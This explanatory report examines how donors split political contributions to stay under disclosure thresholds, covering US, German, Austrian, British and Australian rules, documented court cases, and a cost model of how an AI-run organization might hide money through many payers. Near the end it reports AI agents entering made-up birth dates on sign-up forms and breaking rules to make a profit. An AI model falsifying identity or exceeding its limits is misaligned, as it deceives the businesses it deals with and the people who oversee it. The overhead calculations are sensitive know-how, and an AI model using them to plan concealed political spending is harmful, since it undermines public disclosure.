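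A local party organization doesn't share a contribution limit with its state party until it crosses the threshold for registering with the FEC, according to the FEC's *Affiliation and contribution limits*. Below that threshold, it may give federal candidates up to $1,000 in total in a calendar year, if it has no other federal spending.

A related rule bars donors from routing extra money to a candidate through another committee. A person who has given to a candidate may also give to a committee that supports that candidate, unless he knows that a substantial part of the second gift will go to the candidate or he keeps control of the money.

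### The gap in disclosure

Federal law has no general rule that adds together the payments of separate companies for disclosure, even if the same person controls them. The affiliation rule, which begins "For the purposes of the contribution limitations", limits how much related committees may give. It does not combine their payments, or those of ordinary companies, to determine whether they have crossed a reporting threshold.

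Affiliation has some effect on disclosure. A committee must name its affiliates when it registers and list transfers from them in its reports. These duties help investigators find connected committees, but not companies that never register as committees.

The gap is clearest in advertising. Suppose one person controls ten corporations, and each spends $9,000 on television ads that mention a senator a month before the election without urging a vote either way. Each corporation is below the $10,000 reporting threshold, and no rule expressly adds their spending together. A single corporation that spent the same $90,000 would have to report it within 24 hours.

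A spender that crosses the threshold must file an electioneering statement naming anyone "sharing or exercising direction or control" over its activities. In an example from the FEC's *Electioneering communications*, a corporation airs a $15,000 radio ad with money from a friend of its president, and the form names both the president and the friend. But the threshold applies to each company separately, so the law requires these names only from a company whose own spending crosses it.

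The regulator might argue that ten companies acting together are one spender. In the FEC's words, the duty to report independent expenditures applies to every "person, group of persons or organization", and a set of companies under one controller could arguably be such a group. But the disclosure rules, unlike the affiliation rules, don't list factors for deciding when separate companies become a group, so neither a spender nor an investigator could be sure whether the argument would succeed.

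Lobbying guidance from the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House also treats affiliated companies separately. A parent company and each of its subsidiaries count only their own lobbying when deciding whether they must register. Ten subsidiaries that each spent $15,000 a quarter on their own lobbyists would together spend $150,000 without any of them reaching the $16,000 threshold. The guidance does not have the force of law, so a court could disagree.

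Under the same guidance, a subsidiary's registration can reveal its parent. The subsidiary must list any other organization that contributes more than $5,000 in a quarter to its lobbying and actively takes part in planning, supervising or controlling that lobbying. A trade association member that only pays dues doesn't count as active, but one whose representative helps choose the lobbyists does. The rules for foreign owners are stricter. If a foreign company owns the client through a chain of other foreign companies, the registration must name every company in the chain.

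When several subsidiaries share a lobbyist and have little say over the work, their parent may register as the real employer. This is a sensible option for a parent that wants to comply, but it does little about one that is hiding.

AI may create another gap in lobbying registration. The guidance defines a lobbyist as an individual who makes more than one lobbying contact and, over three months, spends at least 20 percent of their time for a client on lobbying. An organization without such a person does not have to register, however much it spends. If software wrote the messages to officials and employees did little more than send them, the organization might have no lobbyist under this definition.

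Congress has written one disclosure rule that adds together different people's contributions because one fundraiser collected them, a practice called bundling. Candidates' committees, party committees and leadership PACs, which politicians run to support their allies, must name any registered lobbyist who provides them with two or more bundled contributions that together exceed a threshold, usually within a half-year. Gifts from the lobbyist or the lobbyist's spouse do not count towards it. The threshold was originally $15,000, and the FEC adjusts it each year to reflect inflation since 2006. It was roughly $23,000 in 2025, according to the FEC's *Lobbyist bundling disclosure threshold increases (2025)* (2025).

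The FEC notes that the bundling rule also covers political committees that a lobbyist "established or controls". The rule shows that Congress can require payments to be added together by organizer instead of by payer. But it applies only to gifts that a committee can link to a lobbyist, so it does not cover a controller who is not a registered lobbyist.

### Germany and Austria make splitting an offence

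Under Section 31d of Germany's Parties Act, a recipient who divides a donation into parts and enters them in the books separately, or has someone else do so, faces up to three years in prison. As with structuring, the person must intend to conceal where the party's money came from or how it was used, or to evade public accounting. Leiden University's *Germany* (2004), an English translation of the act, already contains the offence in almost the same words.

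The German law, as published by the justice ministry (Bundesministerium der Justiz), also lets someone avoid punishment by reporting an error in the party's accounts before the authorities or the public know of it and disclosing all the facts. That gives a party treasurer who discovers split donations a strong reason to report them early.

The splitting offence covers only recipients. Donors can be punished under a different part of section 31d, which applies to anyone who causes a party's financial report to contain false information about its income. If a party unknowingly lists ten straw donors, or lists nobody because each gift was small, its report is false, and the person who arranged the gifts caused that.

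Austria expressly penalizes both recipients and donors for splitting donations. According to JUSLINE's reproduction of the provision, *§ 12a PartG Verwaltungsstrafen*, a recipient who deliberately divides a donation to get around certain reporting duties and restrictions faces a fine of up to €20,000. A donor who deliberately divides one faces a fine of up to €15,000. An independent panel imposes these fines, which are administrative rather than criminal.

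The donor's offence in Austria covers only evasion of one paragraph of the act, and the donor also forfeits whatever exceeds "the permitted amount". That penalty fits a cap on donations better than a disclosure threshold. A donor who splits a gift only to keep his name private may therefore not commit the offence, although a recipient who helps him by dividing the gift in the books may.

Under the Austrian provision, a person can also be fined up to €50,000 for telling a donor to support a party by paying another legal entity, in order to keep the money out of the party's accounts. The fine applies if the donation exceeds €7,500 in a calendar year.

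### The Munich test for straw donors and separate companies

In February 2023, a Munich regional court convicted two managers of a property company that had channelled gifts to a local party branch through its employees. The ruling, LG München I's *Voraussetzungen der Strafbarkeit wegen Vorteilsgewährung bei Wechsel des Aufgabenkreises des Amtsträgers* (2023), made it clearer how German law applies to a donor with several payers. The threshold for naming a donor is €10,000 in a calendar year, and the judges had to decide whose gifts to add together.

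The court started from the rule that the threshold applies to the total one natural or legal person gives the whole party. A straw donor appears to be the giver but only passes on money that someone else has provided in advance for that purpose, intending to hide its origin. Such gifts count as coming from the person who provided the money. The court therefore added the employees' gifts to those the company had made under its own name, and the total was well above €10,000 in each of four years.

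However, the law does not add together gifts that legally separate persons make from their own assets, even if a third party suggested them, arranged them or later paid the givers back. The court took this distinction from a July 2001 report by an independent commission of experts on party financing, and held that it applies despite lawmakers' efforts to stop people from dividing large donations.

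Timing therefore matters. The judges counted the gifts for which the company paid the employees before or when they gave. They also noted that the company had not deducted these payments from wages or commissions it owed, which supported the view that the money had never really become the employees' own. A gift that the company reimbursed later might fall outside the test, whereas American law would treat both arrangements as gifts in another's name.

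The managers were guilty although neither wrote the party's report. An office manager had entered the false information, believing that the employees were giving their own money. The court held that outsiders can cause a false report if they use their superior knowledge to control what goes into it. This reasoning would also apply to an outsider who arranges split gifts without the party's knowledge.

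If one person controlled ten German companies and told each to give a party €10,000 from its own earnings, the party would not have to name any of them. If the controller instead moved money into the companies' accounts shortly beforehand so that they could pass it on, the companies would look like straw donors. An investigator would have to trace the money to tell the two cases apart.

The ruling gives that conclusion only limited support, because it followed a plea agreement and concerned employees, not sister companies. Another court could find that a company that exists mainly to make donations has no real assets of its own.

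### Small gifts and party branches

German law adds together a donor's gifts to a party and all its regional associations, so a donor can't avoid the €10,000 threshold by giving €2,000 to each of ten local branches. Each association has to submit a complete list of its contributors with their names and addresses, and the national party merges the lists to find each person's total for the year. Membership dues and the payments that elected officials make to their parties also count toward the total.

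Donors can still delay disclosure by splitting a donation. A German party must report a single donation above €35,000 immediately, but it only has to include smaller ones in its annual report. A donor who made three gifts of €30,000 would be named in that report, possibly long after the election. The American 48-hour notice has the same weakness, but with smaller sums.

In the United States, when state and local party committees report separately, each counts only what a donor gives to it toward the $200 reporting threshold, but they share a limit on how much they may accept from one person.

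Since January 2024, British parties have had to report a donor whose gifts in a calendar year total more than £11,180 to the central party or more than £2,230 to a local accounting unit. Parties may leave gifts of £500 or less out of these totals. To stop donors from exploiting that allowance, the Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000 requires a person who makes many such gifts to report them to the Electoral Commission once they pass a set total. This safeguard is weak because it relies on donors to report gifts they may want to hide.

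In July 2025 the British government proposed allowing a company to donate only if it had earned enough money in Britain or Ireland to cover the gift. This would make newly formed shell companies much less useful for splitting donations, but it would not stop someone who controls several profitable companies from splitting donations among them.

Until the end of 2026, an Australian party that totals a donor's gifts for the financial year may leave out every gift at or below the disclosure threshold, which is above 17,000 Australian dollars. A donor could give 15,000 dollars several times and the party would not have to name him. The donor has to count all the gifts and file his own return, so the public again depends on his honesty. From 1 January 2027, the threshold falls to 5,000 dollars, before any adjustment for inflation, and a new running total will add together repeated gifts to one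 branch, but not gifts spread across several.

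## What do known cases of split political money show?

Courts in Germany and the United States have dealt with several people who divided a large political gift into smaller ones. The German cases are the best documented, because judges listed every payment. The organizers used a few payers and repeated almost the same amount each time, and the parties saw the pattern but did not act on it. The best-known American accusations concern small gifts made online, and the evidence that anyone split a large sum is much weaker in those accusations.

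### Seventeen transfers for Alice Weidel

Alice Weidel was the lead candidate of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a right-wing party, in the 2017 federal election. Between 14 July and 13 September that year, her local party branch near Lake Constance received 17 transfers labelled as a campaign donation for her social media. According to OVG Berlin-Brandenburg's *Urteil vom 02.03.2023* (2023), the judgment of an administrative appeals court, two Swiss companies sent 16 transfers of 9,000 Swiss francs and one of 6,000. The branch received the total of 150,000 francs as €132,005.52.

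The transfers also followed a regular schedule, with one arriving every Tuesday and another every Wednesday for six weeks from 25 July. But a search for gifts of between €9,000 and €10,000 would have missed them all, because each was for 9,000 francs, which converted to between €7,810 and €8,138.

In August, after the eighth donation, the branch treasurer wrote to the state party's treasurer that a patron from Switzerland was supporting Weidel with several thousand francs a week, and asked whether she had to report it. He replied that money paid into the branch's account counted as ordinary donations, and suggested a table comparing the donations with campaign spending. The court found no sign that anyone in the party looked into the source of the money that year.

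It is unclear which threshold the sender wanted to avoid. Germany adds up a donor's payments, so the second transfer already took the sender past the €10,000 threshold for naming donors. Splitting the money did avoid the duty to report a large single donation immediately, which at the time applied above €50,000. But the companies' manager told investigators that he had divided the money for practical reasons and because he believed transfers above 10,000 francs or euros involved more formalities. If that is true, he was trying to avoid paperwork for the transfers and may not have been thinking about the political thresholds.

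The money came from outside the companies. A week before the first transfer, 155,000 francs arrived in one company's account, labelled as remuneration. The manager said that an old friend, a successful German businessman, had asked him to pass on 150,000 francs because the friend did not want to donate personally. The court saw signs pointing to a particular German citizen, but nobody has conclusively identified the donor.

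German media made the donations public on 11 November 2018. The federal parliament's administration opened an inquiry the next day, and prosecutors in Konstanz began their own. The branch had already returned 16 of the 17 transfers in April 2018. According to the treasurer, Weidel had asked whether she needed to declare the money as a member of parliament.

When the party asked who the donors were, the manager sent a list of 14 people. The party then asked who had made which transfer, and he sent a second version with amounts: 13 gifts of 9,500 francs and one of 10,500. These came to 134,000 francs, 16,000 less than the donation, and none of the amounts matched a transfer. Several people on the list told police that the money wasn't theirs and that they had signed statements because someone had promised them €1,000 each. If all 14 had the same offer, the false donors would have cost €14,000,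 more than a tenth of the donation they were supposed to explain. The manager eventually stopped defending the list, saying he had received it from someone else and had no way to check it.

In November 2020 the president of parliament ordered the AfD to pay €396,016.56, three times the value of the donations. A party may not accept more than €500 from a donor it cannot identify, and must pass such money on to the president of parliament without delay. The AfD was penalized for breaking this rule, not because the donations were split. It argued that the transfers were personal gifts to Weidel, which party finance law does not cover, but lost in June 2021 and again on appeal in March 2023.

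Splitting helped the government prove its case. The judges held that several transfers of just under 10,000 francs, from a Swiss company the treasurer did not know, gave her reason to find out who was behind them, and that her failure to do so was at least negligent. The party therefore owed three times the sum it had received, even though it had returned almost all of it. The judgment imposed nothing on the unknown donor.

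### The Regensburg developer

The property developer in the Munich case understood the threshold better. In 2011 a Social Democratic politician who hoped to become mayor of Regensburg, in Bavaria, asked him for donations. The developer agreed but said he would spread the money over several years and several people so that he wouldn't appear in the party's reports. The regional court, LG München I, based this account on the confessions of the developer and his fellow manager.

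The politician chaired a local party branch with 22 members, which had raised only €3,000 in 2010. Between September 2011 and March 2016, the branch received €475,470 from the developer's circle in 48 payments, 45 of €9,900 and three of €9,990.

| Year | Payers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 6 | €59,400 |
| 2012 | 5 | €49,500 |
| 2013 | 11 | €108,900 |
| 2014 | 11 | €108,900 |
| 2015 | 11 | €109,170 |
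| 2016, to 1 March | 4 | €39,600 |

The reporting threshold applied to each payer's total for the year. No payer gave to the branch more than once in a calendar year, so the developer could only increase the total by finding more payers. By 2013 he was using his company, himself and his wife as a couple, his mother-in-law, his fellow manager and seven employees. These eleven payers could give at most €110,000 a year without being named, and from 2013 to 2015 they gave about 99 percent of that.

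The company covered the employees' donations through the payroll, usually as special payments on which it had to withhold tax. The fellow manager told the bookkeepers to work out what gross payment would leave roughly €9,900 after deductions. In February 2013, for example, he and three employees each received €18,750 before tax and about €9,810 after it. A donation of €9,900 therefore cost the company nearly twice that amount, and the calculation left a record in its accounts.

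The dates also linked the payments. The company advanced money to seven employees and the fellow manager on January 13 and 14, 2014, and all eight had donated by the 16th. When employees donated a year later, the company repaid most of them about two weeks afterward, which mattered under the court's test for straw donors.

The same group also gave to a rival party, the conservative CSU. In the summer of 2013 the fellow manager and the seven employees each gave €9,950 to its local branch. Three of them each gave another €9,900 in January 2014, bringing the total to €109,300. Anyone who compared the two parties' donor lists would have found the same eight people giving identical amounts to both.

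At the Social Democratic branch's meetings, the politician read out the donors' names and the amounts and dates of their donations, and passed the lists around. The members accepted the donations unanimously every time. The politician knew the donors were connected to the developer but believed they were giving their own money. The national party's merged list didn't expose the donors, because none appeared to have given more than €10,000 in a year.

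Investigators listened to many telephone calls, and the two managers spent nearly eight weeks in custody from January 2017. The employees became witnesses. In July 2020, while an appeal was pending, the developer asked three of them to sign a letter supporting his account and threatened to dismiss them if they didn't help him. They refused. He gave them notice in March 2021 and told one of them that he blamed the employee's testimony for the conviction.

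In February 2023 the developer received an 18-month suspended prison sentence and a €1.5 million fine. His fellow manager received a 15-month suspended sentence and a €37,500 fine. These penalties also covered giving improper benefits to a public official and, in the developer's case, the attempted coercion of his employees, so they don't show how a German court would punish splitting alone. The company had bought building land from the city in January 2015, in the same week as most of that year's donations. Prosecutors had linked the donations to the sale in a bribery charge, but the court dropped that charge before the verdict.

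### Small gifts and public money in New York City

In New York City, splitting a gift can bring in more public money. The city matches small donations from its residents, and in the 2021 mayoral race it added $8 for every dollar of the first $250. One resident's gift could attract at most $2,000, however large it was. If a spender instead gave 40 residents $250 each to pass on, his $10,000 would bring the campaign another $80,000. A campaign that claims the match has to give the city each donor's name, so secrecy isn't the main attraction.

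The scheme with the clearest numbers was partly set up by the FBI. In 2011 an undercover agent posed as a businessman who wanted to give $16,000 to John Liu, then New York City's comptroller and a likely candidate for mayor. A fundraiser named Xing Wu Pan helped him divide the money among about 20 straw donors at $800 each. This evaded the limit on what one person could give and would have brought in matching funds. In 2013 a federal jury convicted Pan and Liu's former campaign treasurer. Prosecutors did not charge Liu, but the city's Campaign Finance Board refused to give his mayoral campaign any matching funds.

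Eric Adams's successful 2021 campaign for mayor led to several more cases. In July 2023 the Manhattan district attorney charged six people, including a retired police inspector, with using straw donors to obtain matching funds for the campaign. The inspector pleaded guilty to conspiracy the following year. In January 2025 the owner of a construction company admitted in federal court that he had used his employees as straw donors to Adams, much as the Regensburg developer had.

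Federal prosecutors also charged Adams himself in September 2024, alleging among other things that he sought illegal straw donations and used them to claim public money. He pleaded not guilty. A judge dismissed the case in April 2025 at the Justice Department's request, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

### The allegations against ActBlue

The largest accusation of splitting in American politics concerns ActBlue, the Democratic fundraising platform, which processed about $1.15 billion in the first half of 2026. Republicans allege that someone has been sending large, possibly foreign, sums through it as small gifts in other people's names without their knowledge, a practice many Republicans call smurfing.

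In a September 2024 letter, the chairman of the Committee on House Administration (2024), which oversees federal elections, referred to Missouri's attorney general the findings of an investigation into "unwitting 'straw donors'" whose identities others might have used to channel illicit money into campaigns. The following month, Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, asked the federal Justice Department to consider criminal charges.

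Three Republican-led House committees then published a series of staff reports based largely on ActBlue's internal documents. The first appeared on April 2, 2025. According to the Committee on House Administration's *New Staff Report Details ActBlue's Unserious Approach to Fraud Prevention*, the platform made its fraud rules "more lenient" twice in 2024, although its staff knew foreign and domestic fraudsters were using it. In a letter to ActBlue a year later, the House Judiciary Committee (2026) and its partners added that the company had coached employees to accept potentially fraudulent donations.

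On April 24, 2025, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum giving the attorney general 180 days to investigate and report back on a suspected scheme to break large contributions into many smaller ones in other people's names. The memorandum named ActBlue but not WinRed, its Republican counterpart. It cited House findings that ActBlue had detected at least 22 significant fraud campaigns, nearly half with a foreign connection. In one 30-day period of 2024, ActBlue had also detected 237 donations made with prepaid cards from foreign internet addresses.

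Those findings are a reason to check the platform's controls, but they don't show that anyone split a large gift. Americans living abroad may legally donate, so a foreign internet address doesn't prove that a donor is foreign. Fraud on a donation site may also have no political purpose. For example, thieves may make a small donation to test a stolen card. But 237 is only the number that ActBlue detected, and it doesn't show how much ActBlue missed.

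A second staff report, released in April 2026, described the departure of much of ActBlue's legal and compliance staff after the 2024 election. The Committee on House Administration's *New Report Details Illicit Foreign Donations and Mass Resignations at ActBlue* says that five current or former employees invoked their Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination a total of 146 times. An ActBlue spokesperson replied that the employees were using a constitutional right "in the face of a partisan investigation", according to the Washington Examiner's *ActBlue employees pleaded the Fifth 146 times in depositions*. The witnesses would not confirm when they had worked there. Lawyers often advise witnesses to refuse all questions, because a witness who answers some can lose the right to refuse related ones, so the 146 refusals are poor evidence for any particular allegation.

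The departures are harder to dismiss, since compliance officers are most likely to know about weak controls. But officials who resign over poor fraud checks, or over how a company described them, may not have seen any scheme by donors.

The third report came out in September 2026. The BL:UF's *Republicans Say ActBlue Covered Up Foreign Donations*, a news site's review of the dispute, describes a training guide for new fraud reviewers that included the instruction to "look for reasons to accept contributions". By then, ActBlue's chief executive and a co-founder had also declined to answer the committees' questions. The company called the investigation a partisan attack timed to the midterm elections and cited its own forensic review, which it said undercut one of the committees' central claims.

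Paxton had meanwhile sued ActBlue in a Texas court under a consumer protection law. He alleged that it advertised itself as secure against fraud while accepting gift cards and prepaid cards, which could hide ineligible donors. ActBlue responded with a federal lawsuit in Boston, arguing that Paxton was punishing it for helping to fund James Talarico, his Democratic opponent for the U.S. Senate. On June 11, 2026, Judge Richard Stearns agreed that the Texas suit "was filed in retaliation" for that work and issued a preliminary injunction against it. Paxton appealed. The injunction protects ActBlue from the Texas suit for now, but because it is based on retaliation, it does not settle whether ActBlue's controls were good enough.

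By late September no prosecutor had charged ActBlue and no court had found that it broke the law, The BL:UF reported. Missouri's attorney general opened another investigation that month and demanded records by October 8. At the end of October Bryan Steil, chairman of the Committee on House Administration, still predicted that the Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute, according to Fox News' *ActBlue’s woes not over as top Republican predicts potential DOJ charges* (2026). On November 30, Greenwood (2026) reported in *GOP Investigations of ActBlue Face Uncertain Future* that the pressure on the company appeared to be easing after the midterm elections.

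The accusation of smurfing through ActBlue still lacks the kind of evidence that made the German cases convincing. In Regensburg, judges could name the company that supplied the money, list the people who passed it on and match payroll entries to donations. Even in the Weidel case, where the donor remained unknown, a bank statement showed the whole sum arriving a week before the first transfer. The public case against ActBlue is mainly about how well it screened donations, and weak screening would not show whether smurfing was widespread or rare.

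### Thirteen donors in Senator Schmitt's reports

Republican fundraising produces equally strange records. In 2026 the FEC sent three letters to the campaign committee of Eric Schmitt, a Republican senator from Missouri, asking about contributions that appeared to exceed the legal limit, among other problems. The FEC flagged 13 donors who together appeared almost 5,700 times in his reports and had given $85,672 after corrections, according to the Sedalia Democrat's *FEC questions thousands of donations to Eric Schmitt* (2026), which reprinted an investigation by the Missouri Independent.

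The contributions averaged about $15 per entry and $6,600 per donor. Individual totals ranged from just over the $3,500 limit to more than $10,500. None of the 13 donors lived in Missouri, and none had given to Schmitt when he first ran for the Senate in 2022. One woman from a small community near Austin, Texas, first appeared in federal records in December 2023, with a gift of $78.08 through WinRed. By October 2026 her name had appeared more than 126,000 times across all committees, or well over 100 times a day on average.

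No one makes that many separate decisions to donate. Platforms can process recurring gifts automatically, and a single donation can create several entries as it passes from the platform through a political committee to a candidate. Raw Story's *Eric Schmitt suffers new embarrassment as aide blames 'software error'* (2026) reported that an aide to Schmitt blamed a "software error". The Missouri Independent tried unsuccessfully to reach the donors about the gifts. Its reporters had previously written about a Nebraska veteran who unknowingly became a repeat donor to a Missouri county campaign, and state lawmakers tightened the rules after that story.

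The letters contain no accusation that anyone hid a donor, and the pattern would be a very bad way to hide one. The $200 threshold applies to each donor's running total, so keeping $85,672 off the public list would take at least 429 names. Thirteen names could hide at most $2,600, and thousands of small entries under those names only attract attention.

The same reasoning applies to Democratic donors who appear thousands of times in ActBlue's records. A thief using someone else's identity might still prefer small payments, because the victim or the card company would be less likely to notice them. An investigator would have to find out whose card was charged, which the public records do not show.

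### What the proven cases share

In the two German cases, a single source supplied most of the money shortly before or after the gifts. The organizers also repeated amounts, using 9,000 francs in one case and €9,900 in the other. They probably did so for convenience, since it is easiest to give a dozen people the same instruction. An AI-run organization would not have that reason to repeat an amount.

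The repeated amounts alone did not start either investigation. The AfD's treasurer asked about the weekly transfers but kept accepting them, and the Regensburg branch approved its donor lists year after year. Unlike a bank, a party can spend the money it accepts, so it has a reason not to question donations.

People supplied much of the decisive evidence. Supposed donors in the Weidel case admitted that someone had promised to pay them, the developer's employees refused to change their accounts despite being threatened with dismissal, and Pan explained his methods to an FBI agent. Each additional payer raises the risk of exposure. If each had an independent 2 percent chance of exposing a scheme, the chance of exposure would be 20 percent with 11 payers and 64 percent with 50. With the 429 payers needed to hide $85,672 from the FEC's public list, exposure would be almost certain.

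If that is roughly right, schemes with hundreds of human payers should be exposed more often than small ones. The German schemes and the New York sting involved between two and about 20 payers, which suggests that human organizers rarely recruit hundreds. Three cases are far too few to be confident about that, and the sample is biased because it includes only schemes that someone discovered. It would miss organizers who used unrelated payers, varied the amounts and kept everyone quiet, so these cases cannot show how common splitting is or how well the most careful organizers do it.

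## What would splitting cost an AI-run organization, and is there an easier way to hide?

An AI-run organization could hide political money by splitting it, but if the reporting threshold is low, it would need thousands of payers. AI would make those payers cheaper to run, but it wouldn't remove registration fees or identity checks. In American federal politics, an easier way to hide the money is to send the whole sum through one nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors.

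### The cost of hiding a dollar

Suppose the law lets each payer give up to T without being named in a report, and each payer costs c to create and maintain. To hide a sum S, a spender needs S/T payers, which together cost c × S/T. The overhead on each hidden dollar is therefore c/T.

With a $200 threshold, hiding $1 million takes 5,000 payers. If each payer costs $100, the spender pays an extra $500,000, or 50 percent. With a $10,000 threshold, the same million takes 100 payers and costs an extra $10,000, or 1 percent.

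Real thresholds cover this whole range. The table gives amounts in each country's own currency and assumes each payer gives to one recipient, or buys its own ads, in a single year.

| Rule | Most a payer can give or spend unseen | Payers needed to hide 1 million | Overhead if a payer costs 100 | Overhead if a payer costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US committee names a donor | $200 | 5,000 | 50% | 500% |
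| Australian party branch discloses a donor, from January 2027 | A$5,000 | 200 | 2% | 20% |
| US company reports electioneering communications | $10,000 | 100 | 1% | 10% |
| German party names a donor | €10,000 | 100 | 1% | 10% |
| British central party reports a donor | £11,180 | 90 | 0.9% | 9% |

A low threshold with a running total therefore makes splitting across payers expensive, and a high one makes it cheap.

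The cost of 100 is a convenient assumption, and using people as donors has cost much more. Supposed donors in the Weidel case expected €1,000 each, and in Regensburg payroll deductions could add 89 percent to the cost of an employee's gift. A determined spender might therefore accept an overhead of 50 percent.

In the simple model, each payer also gives only once. But most running totals reset every year and cover only one recipient, so a spender can use the same payer repeatedly. Suppose a payer costs s to set up and a per year to maintain, lasts n years, and gives T each year to each of R recipients. Its overhead is (s + a × n) / (R × n × T). With a $200 threshold, a payer that costs $100 to set up and $50 a year to maintain has an overhead of 75 percent if it makes one gift and then closes. If it instead gives $200 a year to each of five committees for four years, it hides $4,000 at a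 cost of $300, and the overhead falls to 7.5 percent.

A patient organization that wants friendly lawmakers in general could use most of that saving, but a spender who wants to help one candidate in one election couldn't. For lawmakers writing reporting rules, the period and the recipients that a running total covers can therefore matter as much as the dollar amount.

The cost c may also change as the number of payers grows. The Regensburg developer started with people close to him, and his hundredth recruit would probably have been harder to find and trust than his tenth. Software doesn't rely on a circle of acquaintances that can run out. If it pays through companies it runs itself, the work per payer might even fall as the number rises, because it can use the same procedures for all of them.

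### Which costs AI can cut

A company that exists to make payments has some costs that are the same whether a person or an AI system runs it. The state charges a fee to register it, and many states charge again every year. It also normally needs a registered agent, a person or firm in the state that accepts legal papers on its behalf. These prices vary a lot from place to place.

The cheapest kind of company is also of little use for splitting payments. An LLC that has one human owner and hasn't chosen to be taxed as a corporation needn't file its own federal income tax return, but campaign finance law treats its gifts as the owner's. To count as a separate donor to a super PAC, the company would usually have to be taxed as a corporation and file its own return every year. AI can do much of the work on that return, but someone still has to sign it.

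Bank identity checks are harder to avoid through automation. Since 2018, American banks have had to identify anyone who owns at least 25 percent of a company that opens an account, as well as someone who controls it. Under the rule that FinCEN proposed in November 2026, a bank would no longer have to repeat the check whenever an existing customer opened another account, as Gayed (2026) explains in *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times*. That wouldn't help a spender with 5,000 new companies, because each would be a new customer. Each would need to give the bank a real person's name, birth date, address and identifying number, which for Americans would have to be a Social Security number.

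FinCEN estimates that companies open about 5.46 million accounts a year, so another 5,000 would hardly change the total. But if one person controls all 5,000 companies, the banks' records connect them. To avoid that, the spender has to find and pay thousands of different people to control the companies, and any of them could reveal the scheme. Paying them also brings c much closer to €1,000 than to $100.

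That leaves bookkeeping, correspondence and coordination. This work grows with every payer, and it is where AI makes the most difference.

Suppose that work takes $400 of staff time per payer each year, and fees and checks cost another $100. If software could do the work for $20, c would fall from $500 to $120. Under a $200 threshold, the overhead would fall from 250 percent to 60 percent, but splitting would still be an expensive way to hide money. Under a $10,000 threshold, it would fall from 5 percent to 1.2 percent. A rich spender could already afford 5 percent, so money was probably never the main obstacle there. Having to trust a hundred people was a bigger obstacle, and AI reduces it only if the payers are companies with few people involved.

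Even $20 may be too low if each payer needs much attention. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), by the startup Bottleneck Labs, describes a test in which seven AI agents each ran a small business for three days. They used about $2,800 worth of AI processing, or $400 each, although almost all of them were idle most of the time. At that rate, 5,000 payers would cost $2 million. The true figure should be much lower, because a company that makes one gift a year needs far less work than a business looking for customers, and one agent could look after many such companies. But at a $200 threshold, even a few dollars of processing per payer adds noticeably to the overhead.

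### Can AI agents already do the work?

Developers have quickly given AI agents control of money. In late 2025, the AI company Anthropic was using its model Claude to run a small shop in its offices. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the model could find suppliers and set prices, but it had no access to a payment system and had to ask a person before buying anything. In another Anthropic experiment, *Project Deal*, agents bought and sold real goods for the company's staff without needing anyone's approval.

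By the summer of 2026, startups were giving AI agents working bank accounts. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an agent that received a checking account with $250, a virtual Visa card with $100 and 24 hours to build up an existing iPhone app. It ended the day with $250.50 and no new revenue. In a later test of seven models, the company gave each one $300 in a checking account, its own payment processing and an unlocked computer.

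The most recent test used stronger models. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists the results of 15 real online businesses, five run by each of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card and the ability to create more agents. The businesses started on November 30, 2026 and ran for 77 hours without human help.

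In these experiments, people had already supplied the bank accounts. The results show that models can use an account, which is the easy part, but provide little evidence about whether models could open thousands of accounts in different names.

There is a little evidence on how models behave when they have to identify themselves on a form. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates when signing up for services. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to do so, calling it "a false statement about identity". GPT-6.2 Astra wouldn't accept a website's terms of service on behalf of its business, and it asked for human help 21 times. A model that refuses to invent a birth date would be poorly suited to managing fictitious donors, but a controller could choose a different model. Even then, a bank checks birth dates more carefully than most websites do.

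AI agents seem well able to handle ordinary paperwork. In the spring of 2026, Andon Labs put an agent based on Google's Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm, while people made the coffee. The agent arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). Setting up a company requires much the same skills as these tasks.

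The café's agent did worse at keeping track of what it had done. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, bought canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used, and ordered too much bread on some days and none in time on others. A member of Andon Labs' staff explained that the agent lost track of old orders once they no longer fitted into the text it could process at one time. Splitting requires an accurate record of past payments, because one forgotten gift can take a payer over the threshold. An ordinary database would solve most of the problem, though, and newer models are better at long tasks.

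AI models are getting better at running simulated businesses. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates prices, deals with late deliveries and refunds unhappy customers, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. GPT-6 Astra led the September 2026 leaderboard with an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs, and the record had been rising by roughly $800 a month. The best models kept working steadily to the end of the year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times the leader's result. Keeping accounts for a group of inactive companies is much simpler than bargaining with dishonest suppliers.

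### Why it matters whether the companies make money

All 15 businesses in Andon Labs' November test lost money. Their losses ranged from $18 to $503 and totaled $2,742, not counting the cost of AI processing. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but lost the least, mainly because it spent little. The test lasted only three days, and few new human businesses make a profit that quickly.

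The ban on giving in another's name may not apply to companies that give their own earnings. At present, an AI-run organization would find it hard to create a hundred small companies that really earn what they give. It would have to supply them with the money, which would make them straw donors, and bank transfers would prove it. An established group that already owns many profitable subsidiaries is in a much better position, whether or not AI runs it.

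### Breaking rules to make a profit

None of these tests asked a model to make a political payment, but in several of them, models broke rules or got around limits when their only instruction was to make money.

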